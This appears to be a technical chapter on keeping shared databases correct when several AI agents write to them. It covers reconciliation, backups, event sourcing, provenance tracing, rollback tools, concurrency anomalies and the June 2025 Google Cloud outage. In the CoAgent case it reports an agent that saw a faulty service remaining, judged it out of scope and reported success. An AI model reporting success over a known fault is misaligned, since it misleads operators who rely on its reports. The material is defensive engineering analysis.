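The post argues that quiet failures tend to become irreversible. Unlike a loud failure, which people notice while a good copy still exists, a quiet error stays in place while other records and programs build on it. At the supplier, correcting the wrong receipt after a few weeks would not undo the needless orders or the refused sale.

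Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on running large services, reports a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The most common losses that users noticed came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest recoveries involved small amounts of corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the bug went live.

Ordinary monitoring checks for error messages and slow responses, so it is little help in finding wrong values that cause neither. To find them, someone has to compare the values with another source.

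### Comparing records with outside evidence

Reconciliation is the comparison of stored records with a separately produced record of the same facts. It works only if the agents can't write both sides. The parts supplier has several outside records it could use:

| Supplier's record | Outside record | What the comparison can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Manufacturers' delivery notes | Wrong, missing or invented receipts | Cartons that are on the note but never arrived |
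| Payments | Bank statements | Payments made twice or never sent | A correctly recorded payment of a false invoice |
| Stock | A count of the shelves | Any difference in quantity | When and how the difference arose |

The comparison has to run in both directions. Looking up a delivery note for each receipt exposes invented receipts, but finding deliveries that nobody recorded requires looking up a receipt for each note. Comparing totals is quicker but less reliable, because a receipt that is 440 too low and another that is 440 too high cancel out. Some differences are harmless, such as when the supplier records a payment on Friday and the bank lists it on Monday.

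The more often the company compares its records, the fewer errors can build up. If r undetected errors enter the database each day and a comparison every T days catches them all, the database contains at most about r × T errors at any time. With 20 errors a day, that is about 20 for a daily comparison and 600 for a monthly one. Errors that the comparison can't detect keep accumulating however often it runs. If it misses 10% of the 20 daily errors, two more stay in the database each day, or 730 after a year.

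Explain Analyze gives a hypothetical example of what happens without a regular comparison. A software company marks cancelled subscriptions as deleted but keeps the rows. An agent writes a report of monthly revenue by region without excluding those rows, so the report counts cancelled subscriptions as income. The error is tiny at first. A year later, the figures for some regions are 10% to 15% too high, and the finance department discovers the error when it compares the report with the amounts it has billed.

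Marking rows as deleted is called soft deletion, and Google recommends it as the first defence against accidental deletion. It makes an obvious failure easy to reverse, but as the example shows, any query that doesn't exclude the marked rows can cause a failure that is hard to notice.

### Backups that are old enough

A backup can help with a quiet error only if it is older than the error. If a company keeps daily backups for 14 days and notices on 1 July that an agent overwrote a correct price on 1 June, its oldest backup is from 17 June and already contains the wrong price. If the company also kept the last backup of each month for a year, it would still have the one from 31 May, without having to keep every daily backup for longer.

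Few companies know how long they take to detect wrong records. Pan's *The Data Rollback Problem*, a blog post, puts the median detection time for AI data incidents at about four and a half days but gives no source. A company can measure its own delay by noting, for each error it finds, when the agent wrote the record and when someone noticed the error. The result will probably be too low, because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

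Even a backup that is old enough is a poor way to fix unnoticed errors. Restoring the larger company's whole database to its state 30 days ago would discard about 300,000 changes to remove 600 errors. It's usually better to load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the affected rows, although Google warns that merging old data with current data makes a restore much more complicated. No backup has the right figure for the bearings. The copy from before the delivery shows none in stock, and the correct figure, 480, was never in the database, so it has to come from the delivery note or a physical count.

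Backups remain essential for failures that are noticed right away. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* explains that they help because they are logically and physically separate from the main database. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so they were neither. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account that no agent can log in to. The program that makes the backups gets a login that can add copies but can't change or delete them, and the storage service removes old copies on a fixed schedule.

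Separate logins don't protect against defects in shared software. Google points out that if a company exports its database to a file on the same file system, a bug in that file system can destroy both the database and the copy. It therefore recommends keeping copies on different kinds of storage.

The company also has to test that it can restore the data. Google has its teams practise restoring data, because a backup that nobody can load is useless. The supplier could do this once a month:

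1. Load the latest backup onto an empty server, without using any file or password from the live system.
2. Measure how long it takes until the agents could work again.
3. Compare a sample of the restored receipts with the delivery notes.

The first step can expose a hidden single point of failure, such as an encryption key that exists only on the server the backup is supposed to replace. The second step measures recovery time, which companies usually limit with a recovery time objective. A recovery point objective limits how much recent data they can lose. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Data Integrity* give the example of GitLab, a code-hosting company that lost six hours of data in 2017. The supplier backs up its database every night, so it could lose up to 24 hours of data.

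### Keeping a history of changes

A stock table that holds only the current quantity may show 40 bearings, but not how the stock reached that number. An append-only log keeps this history, because programs can add entries to it but can't change or remove old ones. Event sourcing makes such a log the main record. The database stores each change as an event, such as "received 40" or "sold 5", and calculates the current stock by adding up the events.

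Corrections are then recorded as new events too. Suppose the supplier receives 480 bearings but records 40, then sells five before anyone notices the error. The log contains +40 and −5, which gives 35. Adding a correction of +440 gives 475, which is the number on the shelf. Overwriting the stock with the 480 from the delivery note would have counted the five sold bearings as still in stock.

Pan notes that event sourcing takes more storage and makes queries slower, because the database has to add up events instead of reading one row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar separation for agents' memories. The original events go into a record that no model may revise, and the system can rebuild summaries and extracted facts from it at any time. This seems sensible, although according to the book, nobody has compared such storage designs in a controlled test.

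A log can also help to undo one old change while keeping later ones. *Baseline* (2025) defines the goal of this selective undo as the state that would have resulted if the old change had never happened but all later changes still had. That definition works well for the five sold bearings but badly for the purchasing agent's order, which it would keep even though the agent would never have placed it if the stock record had been right.

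### Tracing what came from a bad record

To find such orders, the company needs provenance, a stored account of who or what wrote each record, when, and from which evidence. For an agent's write, that should include the agent's own login, the delivery note or other document it used, and the records it read before deciding. If the purchase order names the stock figure that triggered it, and the stock figure names its receipts, a program can trace the damage:

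```
affected = the wrong receipt
repeat:
    find records whose provenance names an affected record
    add them to affected
until there is nothing new to add
```

Tracing the effects of the wrong receipt leads to the stock figure, then to the purchase order and the refused sale, and then to the support agent's note about a shortage. Some of these records may still be right. If the customer also had unpaid bills, for example, the sales agent would have refused the order whatever the stock was. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a database method for handling such cases, Delete and Rederive, which removes everything that might be affected and then restores whatever still has other support.

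*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents' memories. It withdraws everything derived from a bad record before repairing anything, so that agents can't use the affected items in the meantime. Then it rebuilds what it can and returns only the items that pass a test. When the researchers deleted or changed source records in six existing memory systems, agents could still use 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, compared with 0% with MemoRepair.

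The zero follows from the design and the test's assumptions, because the system withdraws every item that the provenance links to the bad record, and the test assumed that the provenance was complete. The repair results are more informative. MemoRepair rebuilt 91% to 94% as many items as a method that attempts every repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even the exhaustive method rebuilt fewer than half of the items it classified as repairable, so many stayed withdrawn.

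Agents rarely work out such consequences by themselves. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories in which one fact changed and others depended on it. When a stated rule gave the new value of a dependent fact, the systems answered correctly 3% of the time. When no rule gave it and the right answer was "uncertain", they were correct 1% of the time. Most had stored both the rule and the change but failed to retrieve or use the change when answering. Using Claude Opus 4.7 inside one of the systems closed part of the gap at about 70 times the cost. The systems were tested on memories of conversations rather than business records, and the basic tests used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Still, the result is a good reason to have a program follow stored links instead of asking an agent what else might be wrong.

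Missing links are the main weakness of tracing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, checked more than 5.5 million states of their repair system and found none in which it had missed a recorded dependent. But they acknowledge that the system never repairs a dependent record if nobody recorded the link to it. A log of which rows each agent read can fill some gaps, but it also flags records that the wrong figure didn't influence.

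Tracing also misses separate errors with the same cause. If the stock agent misread delivery notes for other parts, tracing from the bearings receipt won't find the resulting receipts, because they don't derive from it. To find them, someone has to search for every receipt the agent wrote from a note with the same layout.

### Why a rollback ends at the commit

A database can roll back a transaction before it commits because no other user has seen the changes. After the commit, other programs may have read the changes and acted on them, and the database has no record of most of those actions. Restoring an old row doesn't cancel an order that the purchasing agent has already sent to a manufacturer.

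A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. In Pan's example, an agent misreads a conversation and decides that a customer deserves a $1,000 refund. Other agents pay it, email the customer, and update the accounts, stock records and revenue reports. When someone notices four days later, the company can ask for the money back, enter a reversal in the accounts and send a correction, but the customer has already read the first email.

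*POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in agent systems to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. The pattern splits a long task into steps that commit separately, each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM, a system for groups of agents, prepares these actions when it plans the task.

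Compensating actions can fail too. If a request to cancel an order times out, the supplier should check the order's status before resending it. A correction of +440 needs an idempotency key, like any write that a program may retry.

### Undo tools for agents

Few researchers have worked on finding and undoing wrong records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information over time and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, including those that could only revert a stored fact. Even fewer could undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment.

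Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built one of the more complete systems. A program between the agent and the database handles each change as follows:

1. It checks whether it knows how to undo the request, and rejects the request if it doesn't.
2. It saves the old rows, makes the change and notes which rows are new, all in one transaction.
3. It adds a compensating action to an undo log.
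4. If a user or agent asks to go back, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order and restores the agent's local files and programs to the same moment.

The researchers recorded an agent's requests in 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database and replayed them with and without Planarian. With Planarian, the tasks took 3% longer and each database request took 1.3 times as long. This slowdown is small, but the test did not measure whether anyone notices an error in time.

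Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on, which isn't true at the supplier. Suppose the stock agent wrongly changes a count from 480 to 40, and the sales agent then sells five units. Putting the old row back would return the count to 480 and erase the sale. Planarian is therefore better suited to an agent that works alone and discovers its mistake quickly than to five agents that share a table for weeks.

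*Cordon* (2026) tries to reduce the need for compensation by holding back irreversible actions until it has checked the agent's whole task. This could stop an email if the error is found before the task ends, but not if it is found the following week.

### Repairing the stock error

A correction to the supplier's data won't last if the stock agent keeps misreading delivery notes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 31% of them, an agent or tool had detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that the old plan was based on. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

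The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair their errors. A language model labelled the sample, and no human checked its accuracy. But the supplier has the same kind of problem, because the stock agent's instructions don't tell it to check the unit.

Suppose a warehouse worker counts the bearings after the second delivery. The shelf holds 960 and the database shows 80. The purchasing agent has just ordered another 40 cartons. The supplier could then proceed as follows:

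1. **Stop the spread.** It pauses orders for the bearing and marks the stock figure as unreliable, so that the sales agent passes requests to a person instead of refusing them.
2. **Fix the cause.** It makes the commit service multiply cartons by their contents. Otherwise the next delivery will bring the error back.
3. **Look for similar errors.** It checks every receipt that the stock agent wrote from a note with a per-carton column, whatever the product.
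4. **Correct the count.** It adds 440 for each of the two receipts, with a reference to the original entry and the delivery note. The total is 80 + 880 = 960, which matches the shelf.
5. **Convert the related documents.** The orders and invoices still give the quantity as 40. If they stay that way, the billing agent will compare 40 with 480 and hold back payment of a correct invoice.
6. **Cancel the open purchase order.** Someone asks the manufacturer to cancel it and changes the database only after the manufacturer confirms. Cancelling it only in the database could lead to a delivery that matches no order.
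7. **Reopen the refused sale.** Someone asks the customer whether they still want the 200 bearings, because they may have bought them elsewhere.
8. **Withdraw the shortage note.** The support agent's note stays in the log, marked as wrong, and a person contacts any customers who received the same information.

The payments for the two deliveries can stand, because the manufacturer delivered the 80 cartons it charged for. But the supplier didn't need the second delivery, and the manufacturer may charge a fee to take those 480 bearings back, or refuse to take them. If the third shipment has already left, the supplier could have another 480 it doesn't need. It also can't recover a sale that has gone to a competitor, or undo a decision a customer made after hearing the bearing was scarce.

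## When a check or a split database makes failures worse

After paying for bearings it didn't need, the parts supplier might give each of its five agents a separate database so that one wrong entry could no longer mislead them all. But the agents could then hold conflicting records of facts that have only one right answer. Adding checks to the shared database is also risky, because a check that every write has to pass can block every write when it breaks.

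### The last pump, sold twice

Suppose the supplier has one pump left and two sales agents, one for the website and one for telephone orders. Each agent has its own copy of the stock table, and the copies exchange changes every ten minutes. The website agent sells the pump just after an exchange. The telephone agent's copy still shows one pump, so it can sell the same pump until the next exchange. If the telephone agent gets an order for this pump once an hour on average, the chance of a double sale is 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 15%.

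Both sales pass every constraint, because the stock count in each copy of the database goes from one pump to zero. A program can detect the conflict when the copies next exchange data, but by then both customers have confirmed orders. With one database, a conditional write would accept the first sale and reject the second.

If the supplier splits its database into five, it also has to add each rule, such as a customer's credit limit, in five places, and anyone investigating an error has to piece together five logs of who changed what instead of reading one.

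Companies that sell databases make this argument too. In *Why Agentic Applications Need Deterministic Foundations*, Carter (2025) describes an application that kept its records in CockroachDB and its embeddings (lists of numbers that help a program search text by meaning) in Pinecone, a separate database. Her agents sometimes changed a record but left the old embedding in place. She solved this by keeping both in CockroachDB. Carter works for the company that makes CockroachDB, and she acknowledges that other solutions exist. But any agent that makes two separate commits can fail between them, whichever databases it uses.

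### What one database still lets through

A database's isolation level determines how well it protects simultaneous transactions from each other. *TOKI* (2026) compares three levels on PostgreSQL with up to 16 writers at once. At "read committed", PostgreSQL's default, every run with more than one writer lost updates. At the two stricter levels, "repeatable read" and "serializable", the database cancelled the conflicting write instead.

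Only the "serializable" level, which guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after another, also prevented write skew. In write skew, two transactions read the same records and then change different ones. Suppose the supplier always keeps one pump for emergencies and has one pump in each of its two warehouses. One agent sells the northern pump because the southern one remains, while another sells the southern pump because the northern one remains. Neither agent overwrites the other's change, but no pump is left for emergencies. The tests created such overlaps on purpose, so they show what each level permits, not how often agents' transactions conflict.

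Even the strictest level doesn't protect a task that an agent spreads over several transactions. *CoAgent* records a case on a live cluster, a group of servers that a company manages together. One agent listed the services that ran a faulty software version. Before it repaired three of them, a second agent copied the faulty version from one of these services into a new test service, which was therefore missing from the list. The first agent noticed the new service in its final check but considered it outside its task. Both agents reported success, but the cluster still had a faulty service ready to receive customers' traffic.

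If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the test service would have had the right version. They never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own records to change would not have prevented the error. In ten tasks designed to make agents collide, runs without coordination passed only 13% of the time.

### Checking what an agent has read

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, tests a remedy for errors of this kind. Khan calls them structural race conditions, a term that covers lost updates as well as changes an agent makes to its own record after reading an outdated version of someone else's. S-Bus is a program between the agents and their shared records that works in three steps:

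1. When an agent fetches a record, S-Bus logs the record's version.
2. When the agent submits a change, S-Bus compares the logged versions with the current ones.
3. If any of those records has changed, S-Bus rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and revise its work.

In one experiment, four agents designed a data-processing system together. Each wrote the plan for one component and read the plans for all four. Without the S-Bus check, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated version of another plan, compared with none of 638 with the check. The zero is by design, because S-Bus rejects every such commit it detects. The rate without the check was high because the four agents often wrote at the same time.

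Whether the outdated reads did any harm is less clear. In another test, where each agent had its own record, a language model judged all 300 results coherent when the check was on and all 300 coherent when it was off. No human verified those ratings. An ordinary database can provide the same protection. Khan ran similar workloads on S-Bus, PostgreSQL at its strictest isolation level, and Redis, another database, and none accepted an outdated write in about 810,000 attempts.

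The check led to more contradictions when all four agents wrote to one record. The judge found them in all 90 results with the check, compared with 77 of 90 without it. Without the check, each new write replaced the others, so only one agent's contribution survived each round. With the check, agents whose writes were rejected tried again until most of their contributions were in the record too, and these contradicted each other.

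Agents can also run out of retries. With 16 agents writing to one record, S-Bus rejected about 86% of attempts. If every attempt had that same chance of rejection, an agent limited to five tries would fail about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). Agents that all need to change one record should probably take turns.

### Five ways for simultaneous work to go wrong

A second paper by Khan, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, names five such errors and uses machine-checked proofs to show which safeguards prevent them:

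| Anomaly | What happens | Example at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A value changes while the model is working out what to write | The sales agent promises a delivery date that has just moved |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between the agent's plan and its action | The billing agent plans a refund with a tool the company has just removed |
| Causal cascade | An agent's work is cancelled, but work that relied on it remains | An invoice survives the order it belongs to |
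| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent chose | The customer gets a dispatch notice before the order exists |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from two copies | The last pump sells twice |

Only split view requires more than one copy of the data. The other four can happen with a single database.

Khan tested stale generation in three small workflows with 100 sessions each. Without protection, it occurred in 100%, 0% and 33% of sessions. Locking, which makes other agents wait or give up, eliminated it. Snapshot isolation, which cancels a write if the data behind it has changed, still allowed it in 3% of sessions in one workflow because it didn't check agents that only read a record and passed on a decision. Khan built the workflows to encourage or suppress the error, so these percentages don't show how common it is.

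Other tests suggest that the risk of stale generation, in which an agent works from an outdated value, depends on the system's design. Khan found none in 600 logs from the collection of Cemri and colleagues, but few of those logs had agents reading and changing shared records. It occurred in 90 of 100 sessions based on a common template with a shared workspace. Its effects also varied. When Khan replaced the outdated value with the current one, a reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases, but an editing agent's output did not change in any of 100.

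The errors can also be hard to see in an agent's log. The LangGraph framework runs the tool calls from one model response in parallel. In one test, a model generated five tool calls in the right order, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. With simulated delays, the last call could finish first, so traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The conversation log still listed the calls in the right order.

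Preventing these errors cost little in Khan's three workflows. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) in one of them, and locking raised costs to at most 2.3 times the unprotected level. *CoAgent* reports a much worse result for its colliding tasks, where cancelling and restarting agents took longer than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The number of collisions probably explains the difference, since Khan also found that cost rose in proportion to the share of cancelled attempts.

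### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A check that every request has to pass can do more damage than the errors it is meant to stop. On 12 June 2025 such a check disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. The failure involved conventional automation, as did those at Amazon and Cloudflare, and Google's incident report doesn't mention AI agents. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments suffered that day, reproduces the report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

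Programs use Google's services by sending API requests. A system called Service Control decides whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of use the customer may make of a service. Every region has its own Service Control and its own policy database, but policy changes reach all regions almost at once because quotas apply globally. The outage developed as follows:

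1. On 29 May, Google released code for additional quota checks, one region at a time. The faulty part never ran during the release, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.
2. On 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays Google's first analysis, attributes this to an invalid automated quota update.
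3. Within seconds, the policy reached every region.
4. The new code tried to use a blank field as if it contained data, and Service Control crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

The code had no error handling that could, for example, skip a policy with a blank field and raise an alarm. It also had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn on the new check for a few projects first. Google had released the program in stages, but the data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Because the defect was already in every region, one bad policy was enough to cause the failure, however many regional copies there were.

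Google had built a "red button" bypass to switch off the new check. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the bypass ready after about 25 and finished applying it after 40. Smaller regions recovered first.

In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay. If 10,000 programs each send a request over five minutes instead of in the same second, the database handles an average of about 33 requests a second instead of 10,000. Google had to limit restarts in the us-central1 region and send some requests to other databases, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

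The failure also affected the tools people needed to understand it. Google posted its first notice almost an hour late because its status page depended on the broken systems, and some customers lost their own monitoring. Resources already running mostly kept working, according to BTW Media, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or recovering them. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the company's services were disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes.

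ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that requests to Fitbit timed out or returned server errors, while Spotify kept receiving replies that it was unauthorised. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control kept running and treated the blank fields as a refusal. Google's report doesn't confirm this.

Google promised to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags, add backoff, and keep its monitoring and status page running during an outage. It also plans to divide Service Control into separate modules, so that the service can still handle requests when one check fails, and to release global data gradually enough to detect problems. Regions will then hold different data for a while, which may let a customer briefly exceed a quota, but that does little harm.

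### Failing open and failing closed

When a check breaks, it can fail closed and refuse requests, or fail open and let them through. Suppose the larger company's database and its check each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the check fails closed, the company can write to the database only when both work, so it can't write for about 18 hours a year instead of 9.

If the check fails open, writing continues, but about 9 hours of writes go unchecked. At 10,000 writes a day, that is roughly 3,650 writes, including 73 wrong ones. A check that catches 90% of errors would have stopped about 66 of them. But it misses 7,300 errors a year while it is working, so the extra 66 hardly change the total.

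This calculation assumes the check breaks for reasons unrelated to the data, which wasn't true at Google. If a malformed write crashes a check that fails open, the write that most needed checking gets through. An attacker could cause this too. A better design rejects the write that caused the crash and applies the chosen rule to the others.

The right rule depends on the operation:

| Operation | When the check breaks | Reason |
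|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fail closed and hold it in a queue | Most payments can wait an hour, and a wrong one may be hard to recover |
| Deletion | Fail closed | Keeping data for another day rarely does harm |
| Routine read | Fail open for quotas, closed for access to private data | A stock query above its quota costs little, but a leak is permanent |
| Stock receipt | Fail open, marked as unverified | The warehouse can keep working while the check catches up |

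Google's plan to fail open therefore makes sense for quota checks, but it would be dangerous for the checks that control who can read a customer's files.

Failing open also works only if the system detects that the check has failed. If ThousandEyes is right, some copies of Service Control returned ordinary refusals, which would not trigger a bypass. Amazon's support site had the same weakness when it received invalid account data.

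### One store, several authorities

The supplier can keep one database without letting one login control it, because where a record is stored is separate from who may change, approve or delete it. Ding and colleagues likewise separate a stored item's authority, meaning what permits it to influence an action, from the technology that stores it. One of their examples is a saved credential that still grants access long after the user wanted it to expire.

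| | One login controls everything | Several parties hold separate rights |
|---|---|---|
| One database | One mistake can damage all the data | One version of each fact, with limits on what each party can damage |
| Several databases | Copies can conflict, and one login can damage them all | Damage stays local, but copies can conflict |

Splitting the database while keeping the shared login would give the supplier the disadvantages of both arrangements. With one database and separate rights, the stock agent could only propose receipts, and the commit service could only apply them. A verification program that the finance department controls could read everything and mark a receipt as disputed, but not change its quantity. Anyone who stole the commit service's password could falsify the stock but could not remove the finance department's marks. S-Bus uses a simpler version, in which every agent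 can read a record but only its current owner can write to it.

A database administrator can usually override all these rights, so the supplier should require two people for any change to them. It should also keep delivery notes, backups and a copy of the log where the administrator can't alter them. No agent sells from these copies, so they don't bring back the problem of the last pump.

### Where a separate check is worth its cost

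A company can compare the loss that a check is likely to prevent with what the check costs. Let p be the probability that a write is wrong, d the share of wrong writes that the check catches, L the loss from an error and r the share of that loss the company can recover later. The check is worth adding if

p × d × L × (1 − r) > C,

where C is the cost of checking one write, including staff time, delay, false alarms and the check's own breakdowns. With invented figures, the supplier's results might look like this, assuming that each check catches 90% of errors:

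| Write and check | p | L | r | Loss prevented per write | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock receipt, checked by a program | 2% | £200 | 50% | £1.80 | £0.05 |
| Payment, checked by a person | 0.1% | £5,000 | 60% | £1.80 | £1 |
| Support note, checked by a person | 2% | £2 | 90% | Less than £0.01 | £1 |
| Table deletion, approved by two people | 1% | £100,000 | 90% | £90 | £10 |
| Telephone sale, held for ten minutes | 1% | £50 | 50% | £0.23 | £2 |

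The telephone check costs an average of £2 per customer called, because one in 20 hangs up and each lost sale costs £40. It would be better to let the sale go through and check it afterwards. In the deletion case, if the same login can also delete the backup, r falls to zero and the approvals prevent an average loss of £900 instead of £90.

Often nobody knows p, but the company can calculate how high it must be for the check to pay for itself. For the deletion, that is 10 / (0.9 × 100,000 × 0.1), or about one wrong deletion in 900. This calculation uses the average loss, so if a single £100,000 loss would close the supplier, it should require the two approvals even if wrong deletions are much rarer than that.
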